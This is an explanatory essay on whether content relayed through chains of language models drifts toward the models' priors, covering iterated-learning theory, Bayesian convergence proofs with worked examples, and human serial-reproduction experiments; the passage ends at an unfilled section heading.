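# Drift toward model priors in chains of AI summarization, delegation and distillation

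## What is a model's prior, and what would drift toward it look like?

A language model is a program that writes a continuation of a piece of text, the prompt. Increasingly, that text comes from another model. One model summarizes a report, another rewrites the summary for a different audience, and a third answers questions from the rewrite. A sequence like this, in which each model works from the previous model's output, is a chain, and each step is a hop. Content changes along the chain, and it might move toward the models' prior, which is roughly what they would have written before the source influenced them.

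Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news item and sent it through a hundred hops, each a fresh call to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash given only the previous message. In the original, the City of Riverside will spend $4.7 million to renovate three libraries, with completion expected in September 2026. The library director, Susan Park, says the work will create an estimated 35 jobs. One councilman, Robert Tran, voted against it. He thought the timeline was unrealistic and the budget was likely to grow, and he cited a 2019 parks project that had run 40% over.

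After the hundred hops and a final call that wrote up the result for a human reader, the text still includes the money, the 6–3 vote and the 62% public support, but it omits the jobs. The word "expected" is also gone, and the project now "spans" January 2024 to September 2026, although the original gave January without a year. Councilman Tran's argument remains without his name, and the project itself now faces "a high probability of schedule delays" and overruns of up to 40%. An odd piece of local history has become a generic risk statement that could appear in any project report.

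The model's habits may explain some of these changes, but the missing jobs and the invented year could each have a more ordinary explanation.

### Three kinds of chain

The library story went through a relay chain, in which each step passes a text to the next. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes each new text in such a chain as a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the previous text, the model, the prompt template and the decoding settings. The last three stay the same at every step.

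The decoding setting that matters most is temperature. At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z and picks it with probability proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Greedy decoding, the limit at zero, always picks the top token. Geng and colleagues found that greedy chains soon repeat themselves, while chains with some randomness can keep producing new sentences for a long time. With GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.7, about two-thirds or more of chains were still doing so after 450 hops. A chain's endpoint is therefore often a range of sentences rather than a single one.

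In a delegation chain, an agent, which is a model that acts through tools over many steps, hands a task to another agent or to a later stage of itself. The second case arises because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When an agent's history outgrows the window, the surrounding software may replace it with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. The summary has to preserve goals, rules and half-finished results, so if it drops a qualifier, the agent may later take a wrong action.

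The remaining kind of chain involves training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In distillation, a student model is fine-tuned on the outputs of a teacher model, and can then teach another student. Many rounds of this can lead to model collapse, a loss of diversity or quality. Relaying and delegating change only the text, not the weights, so a chain can approach a fixed prior. In a training chain, the model itself changes at every hop, and its prior may move too.

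### Four things called a prior

In the strict, Bayesian sense, a prior is the probability p(h) that a learner gives each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, the learner updates by the rule p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h). Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, illustrate this with a guess at a man's lifespan from his current age. Suppose, for simplicity, that men live to either 50 or 80 and that the learner starts out thinking the two equally likely. It then meets a man of 40. The chance of meeting him at exactly that age is 1 in 50 if he will die at 50 and 1 in 80 if he will die at 80, so the learner now puts about 62% on the shorter life. If the man were 60, the shorter life would be impossible, and the learner's prior would no longer affect its answer. Priors matter most when there is little evidence.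 For idealized learners of this type, a long enough chain provably ends at the prior.

In a looser sense, a model's prior is its default output, or what it writes with no source to work from. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen models short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," and collected 256,000 continuations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Meta's Llama models leaned toward literature. DeepSeek's models produced religious text in 4.6% of cases, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.

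Those figures depend on the format. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the fixed markup that marks text as a conversation, and when they put it back, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted. For a relay chain, the relevant prior is the model's default within the task, such as how it writes a news summary when the source allows more than one approach. Nobody expects the chain to drift toward the model's most common subjects and turn a story about libraries into one about algorithms.

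A model's prior also includes dispositions that developers add after the main training. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, and post-training, which includes fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on eight prompts that leave the topic open, with fifty completions each. It connects post-training with an implicit commitment to a topic, which narrows the range of answers. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) compares base and post-trained versions of two models in relay chains. Post-training changed the text length and reading difficulty that the chains tended toward, but had little effect on the levels of toxicity or positivity they tended toward.

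The training procedure also has biases that don't depend on the data. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), models learned from model output for ten generations, and runs from different seeds grew more alike, with a measure of the distance between them falling from 0.042 to 0.019. The text drifted toward subject–verb–object order and regular word forms. The paper interprets these changes as reflecting the language model's implicit prior over language. Repeated fitting to limited samples, which affects any model, could equally explain some of them, and convergence alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

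Perez and colleagues prefer the term "attractor" to "prior" because they do not want to assume that language models have priors in the way people do. They define attractors as the fixed points of the repeated process. This precaution seems sensible, but it does not explain the attractors themselves.

### Three rival explanations

The simplest alternative to drift toward a prior is plain loss, where information disappears without moving in any particular direction. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) studies this with a very simple text model that predicts each word from the few before it. The paper fits the model to a corpus, generates a new corpus from it, fits the model to that, and repeats. Rare words and phrases disappear first. If single words are drawn at their frequencies in the old corpus until the new one is the same size, a word that occurred once has about a 37%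 chance of not appearing. For a word that occurred five times, the chance is under 1%. Sampling alone causes this loss, without any preference for one word over another, and a lost word cannot return unless someone adds fresh text.

Much of what happened to the library story fits this. The story shrank to about 50 words on average, and Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the mechanism as compression rather than substitution. Deletion could easily explain the loss of the 35 jobs, but it can't explain the addition of the year 2024. The 40% is harder to classify because the figure survived but now describes a different project. A checklist that looked only for the figure would count it as preserved.

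The change may also come from the instruction. Every hop of the library chain included the request to "share the important parts of this information". A model that leaves out the jobs is following that request, which a hundred-hop chain repeats a hundred times. Genre has a similar effect, because summarizing speech arguably means turning hesitant talk into tidy prose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summaries tended to lose conversational hedges. The size of the loss depended on how the researchers set up the input, and formal hedges did not show the same decline.

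The instruction does not explain every change a model makes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines summaries that turn a finding about a study's participants into a claim about people in general, and argues that a user who asks only for a summary has not asked for that change. One of the prompts it tested told the models to avoid inaccuracies. A change that persists despite such a prompt is hard to attribute to the instruction. Looser instructions give a prior more opportunity to influence the output. Perez and colleagues found that attraction was weakest when models had to rephrase a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it.

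The third rival explanation is copying. After the first hop, no model in the chain has access to the source. If one call adds "2024", every later call can copy it exactly, and the final text looks like something a hundred calls converged on, even though one call made the error and the rest repeated it. An agent that inherits a mistaken plan is in the same position. The remedy is to rerun the chain from the beginning many times. An added year reflects a tendency if it appears in most runs and an accident if it appears in only one, so a single published example isn't enough to tell which it was.

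### Four tests

The starting-point test checks whether chains that start from different texts reach the same endpoint. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hedged to absurdly certain. On a 0–10 scale of assertiveness, the texts began 4.81 points apart and were 0.60 apart after a hundred hops, by which point the original tone made little difference. Passing the test shows that the process loses information about its input, but not why. Chains that delete everything also end up in the same place, and a shared instruction could also make the ten chains converge.

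A chain can even settle somewhere that misrepresents the model's prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) gives an example in which a model estimates a coin's bias from ten flips, and that estimate is used to generate the next ten. If the model has no expectations about coins and repeats the proportion it saw, chance eventually produces ten heads or ten tails, and every later set of flips is the same. The chains end up at the two extremes, as if the model expected every coin to be completely biased. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior".

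Varying the start exposes this, because the chance of ending at all heads equals the starting share of heads, so a chain that starts with seven heads out of ten has a 70% chance. GPT-4o-mini behaved this way, but GPT-4o ended near all heads from every start. Cui and Yu attribute that to GPT-4o avoiding one answer, zero heads, rather than expecting coins always to land heads. We can therefore infer little about GPT-4o's prior from where its chains end, even though they end in about the same place from every start.

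The two-sided test is whether texts on both sides of the endpoint move toward it. The sweetener texts settled around 4.4, with hedged ones rising by up to 1.78 points and assertive ones falling by up to 2.60. This rules out any one-way process, such as a steady loss of hedges, which would have made every text more certain.

This is weaker evidence against plain loss than it looks. The hedged texts are full of "perhaps" and the assertive ones full of "undeniably", so deleting these modifiers would move both groups toward the middle even without a pull toward a prior. One assertive text ended as a bare statement that people use sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight. But one hedged text ended with an explanation about people eating more later in the day that was not in its source. Added material like this is better evidence of a pull than the scores are.

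The most direct check is whether the endpoint matches a prior that someone measured separately. It is also the hardest to run, because the evidence for that prior has to come from outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths ran chains of cause-and-effect judgments with GPT-4, took the endpoint as its prior, and then tested that prior on new judgments from outside the chains. It did better than a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, on three of four measures, mostly by small margins. A match like this links the endpoint to something about the model but does not show which of the four senses of prior is involved. A mismatch may only mean that the researcher measured the wrong prior, for example by asking for an article from scratch when the chain consisted of summaries.

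A final test is whether the endpoint changes when the model changes but the prompt does not. Geng and colleagues had two models repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue" with greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama-3.1-8B alternated between a sentence about a story that "commences" and one about a narrative that "begins". The source sentence and instruction were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

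This model-swap test has two weaknesses. First, models may differ only in how they interpret an instruction. In the chains that Perez and colleagues ran, texts grew shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini, which might reflect different interpretations of the task. Second, the test would miss a prior that all the models share. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models were free to write about anything, and they tended toward the same abstract keywords. Ghafouri and Ferrara used only Gemini 3.0 Flash for the libraries, so we don't know whether another model would also have turned a 2019 parks project into a 40% risk.

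## Why would a chain of learners end at what they already expected?

The main theoretical reason to expect drift toward a prior comes from research on how languages change through iterated learning, in which each learner learns from data that an earlier learner produced. A child hears a limited number of sentences, works out a grammar from them, and later produces the sentences that the next child hears. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that if such learners follow Bayes' rule, the language at the end of a long chain depends on their prior and not on the language the chain started with. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, give the example of English speakers who teach each other Quenya, a language Tolkien invented, and after enough rounds are teaching each other English.

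### The proof

Each learner in the chain does two things. It sees data d and picks a hypothesis h with probability p(h | d), its posterior, which means that it samples from the posterior. It then produces new data from that hypothesis, with probability p(d | h). The next learner sees only these data. If one learner holds hypothesis j, the probability that the next one picks hypothesis i is

q(j→i) = Σ p(i | d) p(d | j),

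where the sum runs over all the data that the first learner could have produced. The transition matrix lists these probabilities for every pair of hypotheses. A stationary distribution is one that a further hop leaves unchanged, and the proof consists of checking that the prior is such a distribution.

Suppose we run many chains at once and, at some hop, the learners' hypotheses follow the prior. The data they produce then have the distribution p(d) = Σ p(d | j) p(j), summed over hypotheses. The next learner picks hypothesis i with probability Σ p(i | d) p(d), summed over data. Bayes' rule says that p(i | d) = p(d | i) p(i) / p(d), so p(d) cancels and leaves p(i) Σ p(d | i). The probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add to 1, so the result is p(i), and the next learners' hypotheses also follow the prior.

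This shows only that a chain stays at the prior once it is there. A standard result about Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the current one, explains why it gets there. A finite Markov chain approaches a single stationary distribution, which here is the prior, from any start if it can get from every state to every other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. Griffiths and Kalish also explain this intuitively, noting that the source influences the chain once, at the beginning, while the prior influences it at every hop.

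An observer of a relay chain sees the texts but not the hypotheses behind them. The distribution of texts also converges, to the p(d) above, which statisticians call the prior predictive distribution. This is the distribution of texts a learner would produce if it drew a hypothesis from its prior and wrote from that. For a language model, it is closer to the default output than to a prior in the strict sense. The texts converge to the same distribution if each learner averages over all hypotheses instead of picking one, so the argument doesn't require a language model to settle on a hypothesis internally.

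### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Each learner passes on a single data point, a or b, which matches the learner's hypothesis 90% of the time. A learner who sees a should put 0.63/0.66, or about 95%, on A. A learner who sees b should put 0.07/0.34, or about 21%, on A.

A learner whose predecessor held A has a 90% chance of seeing a, after which it picks B 4.5% of the time, and a 10% chance of seeing b, after which it picks B 79% of the time. Its total probability of switching to B is therefore about 0.120. The same calculation gives 0.281 for a switch from B to A. The long-run share of A is 0.7, because at that share the switches in each direction balance (0.7 × 0.120 and 0.3 × 0.281 are both about 0.084).

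If all the chains start at B, the share holding A is 28% after one hop, 45% after two, 55% after three and 65% after five. Each hop multiplies the share's distance from 0.7 by 1 − 0.120 − 0.281, or about 0.60.

Individual chains never settle. A chain that reaches A stays there for about eight hops on average before switching, and one that reaches B stays for between three and four. Only the proportion of runs in each state converges, so the final state of a single run is weak evidence about the prior, however long the run.

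### What the theorem assumes

For a chain to end at what the learners already expected, they must all have the same prior and use the same procedure. They must sample from the posterior rather than always pick the most likely hypothesis. The chain must be able to reach every state. The learners must also have the right likelihoods, meaning that their beliefs about how the data were generated are true. A relay chain that repeatedly calls one model easily meets the first condition, but groups of people rarely do. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models behave enough like Bayesian samplers.

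The condition about likelihoods is easy to overlook. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical jury of twelve who take a straw poll on a notepad, where each juror can read the previous vote from the dents left by the pen. Each leans toward the plaintiff with a probability of 60% and treats the previous vote as new evidence about the case, although it adds none because they all heard the same trial. If they treat that vote as 90% reliable, the chain ends with 67% voting for the plaintiff, because they count the same evidence twice.

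The jurors' error is in their beliefs about the data, not in their prior or their sampling. If they really did write down the wrong vote one time in ten, those beliefs would be correct and their opinions would settle at 60%. A model that reads an upstream summary as independent confirmation of what it already expected would be making the same mistake, and a chain of such models could end up beyond the prior.

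### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

Sampling may seem an odd way to learn, because a learner that wants to be right as often as possible should instead be a maximizer, picking the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

In the example, a maximizer with a prior of 0.7 for A picks A after seeing a and B after seeing b, since the posterior for B is then 79%. The data point is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, so the chain switches with a probability of 0.1 both ways, and the long-run share of A is 0.5 regardless of the prior's preference for A. With a prior of 0.95, A is still the more probable hypothesis after the learner sees b, at 68%, so the learner and every learner after it pick A whatever they see. The learner's behavior changes at a prior of exactly 0.9, where the prior is as strong as the data.

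The result changes again if each learner sees two data points instead of one. The two points conflict 18% of the time when a learner who holds B produces them. A maximizer then decides by its prior and picks A, even if its prior for A is only 0.51.

| Prior for A | Samplers | Maximizers, one data point | Maximizers, two data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
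| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The table shows long-run shares of A. When the learners are maximizers, very different priors can lead to the same endpoint, and the endpoint for a given prior can change with how much data each learner sees.

This example is too small to show how the amount of data matters in general. *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths) used 256 miniature languages, each of which puts each of four meanings in one of four classes. A language is fully regular if all its meanings are in the same class. The prior favoured regularity only slightly, making a fully regular language about 1.7 times as probable as one with every meaning in a different class. Together, the four fully regular languages had 2.3% of the prior probability. In chains of maximizers, they made up 58% of the long-run distribution when each learner saw ten examples,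 and 84% when each saw three.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths developed this result in a 2007 paper. Navarro and colleagues, in the 2018 version of their work, summarize it as showing that learners who choose the most probable hypothesis tend to exaggerate the prior, more so the less data each learner sees. Griffiths and Kalish reach a similar but looser conclusion. They show that a chain of learners who choose this way is equivalent to a known statistical algorithm, whose long-run distribution should be roughly centred on the hypotheses with the highest prior probability.

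This seriously complicates attempts to learn about a model's prior from where its chains end. An overwhelming majority at the endpoint may come from a strong preference or from a very weak one that the chain has amplified.

Sampling is like running a language model at a temperature of 1, and maximizing is like greedy decoding. The analogy is loose because a language model applies its temperature to tokens, not to whole hypotheses. At a temperature of 0.5, a learner squares the odds between the two hypotheses before it picks one. With one data point per hop, a hypothesis with a prior of 0.7 then has a long-run share of 0.62, and one with a prior of 0.95 has a long-run share of 0.98. Lowering the temperature can weaken or strengthen the effect of a prior, depending on how strong the prior was.

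### A chain on a continuous scale

Much of what changes in a text is a matter of degree, such as its length or how certain it sounds. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, worked out the theory for this case. In serial reproduction, each participant reproduces what the previous one produced, for example the width of a fish in a picture. Participants see the width with some error, whose variance is σₓ². They also have a prior, a bell curve with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The best estimate of the true width is a weighted average of what they saw and the mean of the prior, so each reproduction is

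xₙ₊₁ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)μ₀ + noise, with λ = 1 / (1 + σₓ²/σ₀²).

Suppose that people expect fish to be 10 cm wide, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and that their perception has a standard deviation of 1 cm. Then λ is 0.8. If the first fish is 20 cm wide, the average reproduction is 18 cm after one hop, 16.4 cm after two and about 11.1 cm after ten. If the first fish is 5 cm wide, the average reproduction widens toward 10 cm at the same proportional rate. Each hop removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so most of the movement happens early. A researcher who looks only at the reproductions after a hundred hops would miss the early hops, which reveal the most about the pull.

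The reproductions end up spread around 10 cm with a variance of σₓ² + σ₀², or a standard deviation of about 2.2 cm. Whether the learners sample or maximize matters much less here. If participants store their best estimate instead of a random draw from the posterior, but still reproduce it with some error, the standard deviation falls to about 1.7 cm and the mean stays at 10 cm. Without noise in storage or reproduction, the chain moves straight to 10 cm and stays there.

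The difference from the earlier example comes from rounding. On a continuous scale, a small push from the prior changes the output a little, and the changes add up. When a maximizer has to choose between A and B, a small push has no effect unless it is enough to change the choice. The tone of a relayed text might therefore move steadily toward a model's default, while a name or a yes-or-no claim in the same text stays the same for many hops and then flips.

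### How the bottleneck sets the speed

The bottleneck is the limit on how much information passes from one step to the next. For samplers that meet the theorem's conditions, it affects how quickly the chain converges, but not where it ends. Griffiths and Kalish checked this in simulations with 260 miniature languages. With more data per learner, the chains kept the same language for longer stretches, but the overall frequency of each language still matched the prior.

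Passing on more data at each hop can greatly slow the drift. In the two-hypothesis example, samplers that pass on one data point halve the distance to the prior in about 1.4 hops. This takes about 6 hops with three data points, 20 with five, and 320 with ten. In a hundred hops, a chain with ten data points per hop would cover only a fifth of the distance to its prior.

Noisy data speed up convergence for the same reason. In the Gaussian chain, the speed depends on λ, which is set by the ratio of the perceptual noise to the spread of the prior. If the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 cm to 2 cm, λ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the fish that started at 20 cm is down to 11.25 cm after three hops. A vague prior slows convergence, because the learner gives more weight to what it saw.

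A chain of detailed rewrites should therefore drift more slowly than a chain of one-sentence summaries, even if both eventually reach the same endpoint. A chain that stays close to its source for fifty hops is also weak evidence against a pull toward the prior, since each hop may pass on enough information to delay the drift for a long time.

### Where the theorem stops

Real chains often break one of the conditions, and the consequences depend on which one.

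**Different priors.** When learners have different priors, a chain can end between their average and the more firmly held prior. Navarro and colleagues simulated learners who each passed on ten sentences, some of which followed a grammatical rule. Half of the learners firmly expected about 9% of sentences to follow the rule, and the other half loosely expected 67%. The average expectation was 38%, but the chains ended at 27%.

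The firm learners had more influence on the result because they responded less to what they saw. After seeing ten sentences, they still gave their own prior expectation a weight of 52%, whereas the loosely biased learners gave theirs 23%. Averaging 9% and 67% with those weights gives 27%. In the mixed chain, the loosely biased learners followed the rule only 36% of the time, compared with the 67% they would have reached alone, while the firm ones rose from 9% to just 17.5%. In a mixed chain, the bottleneck also affects the endpoint. By the same calculation, a chain that passed on a hundred sentences per hop would end at 22%, even further from the simple average of 38%. In a pipeline that mixes several language models, the one that responds least to its input would have the most influence on the result.

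**More data at every hop.** The theorem assumes that each learner sees the same amount of data. The chance of picking the wrong hypothesis is then the same at every hop, so an error eventually becomes almost certain. Chazelle and Wang show that a chain can preserve its source forever if the amount of data keeps growing, and that the growth can be very slow for a finite set of hypotheses. The chance of error falls exponentially with the amount of data, so if the amount grows with the logarithm of the hop number, the chances of error shrink fast enough that their sum stays small over an unlimited number of hops.

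In the two-hypothesis example, their formula gives 31 data points at the first hop, 60 at the hundredth and 89 at the ten-thousandth. With these amounts, a chain that starts at B, the less expected hypothesis, stays at B with a probability of at least 95% at every hop.

Continuous quantities are harder to protect, because the prior shifts the estimate slightly at every hop even when no learner makes an outright error. Chazelle and Wang's guarantee for a Gaussian chain holds when the amount of data grows slightly faster than the hop number. If each learner instead learns from a randomly chosen earlier member of the chain, possibly the original teacher, growth slightly faster than logarithmic is enough. Access to earlier versions can therefore replace much of the extra data. Most chains of language models have neither this access nor growing data, since the context window and the requested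 summary length limit what each hop can pass on.

Some chains contain closed sets of states, which they can enter but never leave. If the data in the two-hypothesis example were always right, a chain that started at A or B would stay there forever. Every distribution over A and B, including the prior, would then be stationary, and the starting state would determine where the chain ended. The coin-flipping model that Cui and Yu describe has two closed sets, one at all heads and one at all tails. Sets that are merely hard to leave look much the same in practice. With ten data points per hop, A and B are almost closed for a chain of a hundred hops, and an observer could easily mistake them for two separate attractors.

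**A source that every learner consults.** The theorem also assumes that nothing enters the chain after the start. Suppose instead that every learner sees the source, a single data point b, along with its predecessor's output. Each learner then effectively starts from a probability of 0.21 for A, the posterior after seeing b, instead of 0.7. Because all the learners share this starting point, the theorem applies with 0.21 in place of the prior, and the chain ends at the probability that a single careful reader of the source would give A.

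Navarro and colleagues describe an earlier result in which people use a language to talk about events around them, and the outcome resembles a posterior that takes those events into account, rather than the prior. For chains of language models, the practical difference is whether each model passes on only its summary or also the original document. If the document is included, the chain may still lean toward the prior wherever the document is ambiguous, but the lean does not build up from hop to hop.

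### Loss without a direction

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, is easy to confuse with the convergence theorem. It concerns mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable tells us about another. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

In a relay chain, X is the source, Y is the text at one hop and Z is the text at the next. Information about the source can't increase from hop to hop. The inequality needs far weaker assumptions than the theorem. The learners may have different priors or none, and they don't have to follow Bayes' rule. Each one only has to work from the previous output without seeing the source again.

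Because the inequality is so general, it doesn't show which way a chain will drift. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a chain of samplers starts at A or B. With the prior of 0.7 for A, the learner's hypothesis contains about 0.29 bits of information about the start after one hop, and about 0.005 bits after five. If we swap the priors so that the learners favour B, the amounts are the same, but the chain settles at a 70% chance of B. The maximizers with a prior of 0.7 and one data point per hop also lose almost all the information, but they end at an even split between A and B despite that prior.

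*Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) describes how, when speakers repeat remembered utterances at random, one variant eventually replaces all the others, and which one is a matter of chance. If the speakers are Bayesian learners, their prior acts like a steady rate of mutation and keeps bringing other variants back.

The inequality allows texts to become longer, more specific or even more accurate. A model may correct a garbled but famous date, because the garbled version still shows which event it refers to. It may also replace a correct but unusual date with a more familiar one. The inequality permits both changes, so predicting which to look for requires an account of what the model expects.

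## What did chains of people show, and what does that predict for models?

In the serial reproduction experiments that Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, each participant studied a story or picture and reproduced it from memory for the next person in a chain. In one experiment that Xu and Griffiths describe, English-speaking participants retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. Many of its supernatural details disappeared or were replaced by things more familiar in English culture. In another, participants redrew an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks like an owl, and it gradually became a cat. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct what they remember to fit the expectations of their culture, and that the effect grows along the chain.

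This evidence is fairly weak. Nobody had measured what the participants expected of a ghost story, and an owl might have become a cat because of one bad drawing that everyone afterwards copied. When later researchers repeated one of Bartlett's experiments, with a drawing that was supposed to turn into a face, they found no consistent tendency for it to do so. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) adds that Bartlett himself reported several cases of detailed and accurate recall. Familiar kinds of story may change less when retold. In a later experiment, an urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker survived five retellings better than "The War of the Ghosts" did.

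### Lines and fish

A better test uses a task where people's expectations are already known. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky ran one in a 2007 experiment that Xu and Griffiths cite as support for the theory. Each student learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another by guessing the height and then seeing the right answer. Earlier research had shown that people learn this most easily when height increases linearly with width. After fifty practice trials, the student made fifty guesses without feedback, and these became the practice trials for the next student.

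The 288 students formed 32 chains of nine. Eight chains began with a rising line, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs. In 28 of the 32, the students were producing a rising line within a few generations. Three others settled on a falling line, two of them after starting with one, and the last chain had not settled by the ninth student. The start may still have had some influence, or falling lines may make up a small share of people's prior, but nine generations are too few to tell.

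Xu and Griffiths tested their theory with pictures of fish. Students saw a fish for half a second, then adjusted a second fish to match it. In one version, each student's answers came back later as new pictures, forming three chains per student that started at widths of 2.63, 4.19 and 5.76 cm. Over the second half of the forty trials, the average width was 3.54 cm. The widest chain had shrunk by 2.21 cm on average and the narrowest had grown by 0.91 cm, so the students weren't just making every fish smaller. But Xu and Griffiths left out students whose chains had not converged, so the experiment can't show how often convergence fails.

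In another version, Xu and Griffiths first trained two groups of students to expect fish averaging 3.66 cm and 4.72 cm. The chains ended at 3.20 cm and 3.68 cm, so the group trained on larger fish still ended higher, but the gap was less than half as large as in training. Xu and Griffiths suggest that students combined the training with an everyday expectation of smaller fish. This fits the second group, but the first group ended below both its training average and the 3.54 cm that untrained students reached, and a compromise would fall between those two values. Even with simple shapes and a prior that the researchers had tried to teach, the endpoints only roughly matched the prediction.

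Where the chains settled also depended on what the students thought they were looking at. After training on red fish and blue fish of different typical sizes, 34 of 35 students had chains that settled at two separate sizes when the colours were visible.

Chains behave differently when people only make random errors. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, describe an experiment in which participants resized a picture of a handaxe to match the previous person's as closely as possible. The sizes in different chains spread apart over time, as expected if each person makes a random error of about 3%, whereas fish chains that started far apart came together.

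### What survives in a retold story

Derex and colleagues also review experiments with written stories. Chains of people tend to keep negative information better than positive, and social information better than other kinds. They also keep details that fit a stereotype better than details that contradict it. Drift toward a prior would produce the stereotype result. It is harder to explain why negative information survives better this way, since people don't necessarily expect bad news. They may just find it more worth remembering.

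In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) ran 360 three-person chains using pairs of stories that differed in one detail. Stories with a negative or threatening detail kept more of their information than neutral versions. A disgusting detail (that contaminated feces had probably caused a hospital outbreak) made no significant difference, although an earlier experiment had found that disgust helps. When other participants only said whether they would share the story, the threatening detail lost its advantage. Acerbi suggests that such biases may be stronger when people remember and rewrite a story than when they pass it on unchanged.

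Unexpected details sometimes survive retelling. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) had people listen to invented creation stories and retell each one once. Details that contradict ordinary biology were among those people remembered best. A strange detail may drop out because the listener can't make sense of it, but its strangeness may also make it easier to remember.

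The pattern is clearer for single words. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, ran a large online game of Telephone with spoken sentences. In their example, a listener thinks they heard that someone bought a "bear" at the farmers' market. "Pear" fits the sound slightly less well but was nine times as probable before the word was heard, so the listener should assign an 88% probability to "pear". Language models that use an abstract representation of the preceding words best predicted the changes people made in the game. How surprising a word is in context is therefore a reasonable guide to whether people will change it.

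*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* found that messages about risk became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from chain to chain. People's impressions of the risk were passed on more accurately, because participants altered the messages to fit their own views. In simulations of this behaviour, small biases tended to become more extreme.

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether the original source can correct this. The first person in each of fourteen chains read balanced articles about nuclear energy or food additives and wrote a message for the next person. The messages about nuclear energy became more negative along the chain, while those about food additives showed no significant change. At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch saw only the previous message, while the sixth person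 in the other also saw the original articles. Seeing the articles cut the rate of distorted statements from 61% to 20%, but the messages were not significantly less negative. With so few chains, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Summarizing also has the problem that a short text must leave things out. Penn Today reports that Melumad, Meyer and Kim studied successive summaries of news stories, using data from 11,000 participants. Later summaries were more selective, included more interpretation and leaned toward the negative. *Message distortion in information cascades* separates the effect of the chain from the effect of length. Some crowd workers shortened medical abstracts in several steps, while others shortened the originals directly to the final length. Errors accumulated over the steps, but when the intermediate summaries were good, the final text was less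 distorted than the direct summary.

### Languages, tools and games

Iterated learning experiments with artificial languages show how a weak preference can build up. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Smith and Wonnacott with a language that marked plurals with either "fip" or "tay", without any rule. Most individual adults reproduced the mixture fairly faithfully, but after five generations the most common result was a language in which each noun always took the same marker. Reali and Griffiths also found that unpredictable variation gradually disappeared.

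Accidents helped produce these rules. One participant might happen to use "fip" more often for giraffes, and the next would treat this as a pattern and strengthen it. In an experiment with 150 participants, Smith and colleagues found that rules took hold more slowly when each generation learned from two people's pooled output instead of one person's, presumably because the two people's accidents partly cancelled out.

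Kirby and colleagues found in 2015 that a language keeps its structure only when people have to communicate with it as well as learn it. If ease of learning were all that mattered, the best language would be a useless one with a single word for everything. But the need to communicate does not preserve every feature of a language. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults learned a language with meaningless, unpredictable word endings. When told to match the labels that another participant was producing, they used the most common ending about 80% of the time, compared with 60% in their training.

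Performance improves along some chains. Derex and colleagues ran 53 four-person chains in which each person had 25 minutes to build virtual totem poles, a task that requires discovering simple tools and combining them into better ones. Each person inherited a record of the recipes that had worked for earlier people, and scores rose from generation to generation. Tessler and colleagues reported in 2021 that chains of game players also accumulated knowledge. These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality because a player can learn new things from the game itself, whereas someone who retells a story has only the previous version.

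### How models differ from people

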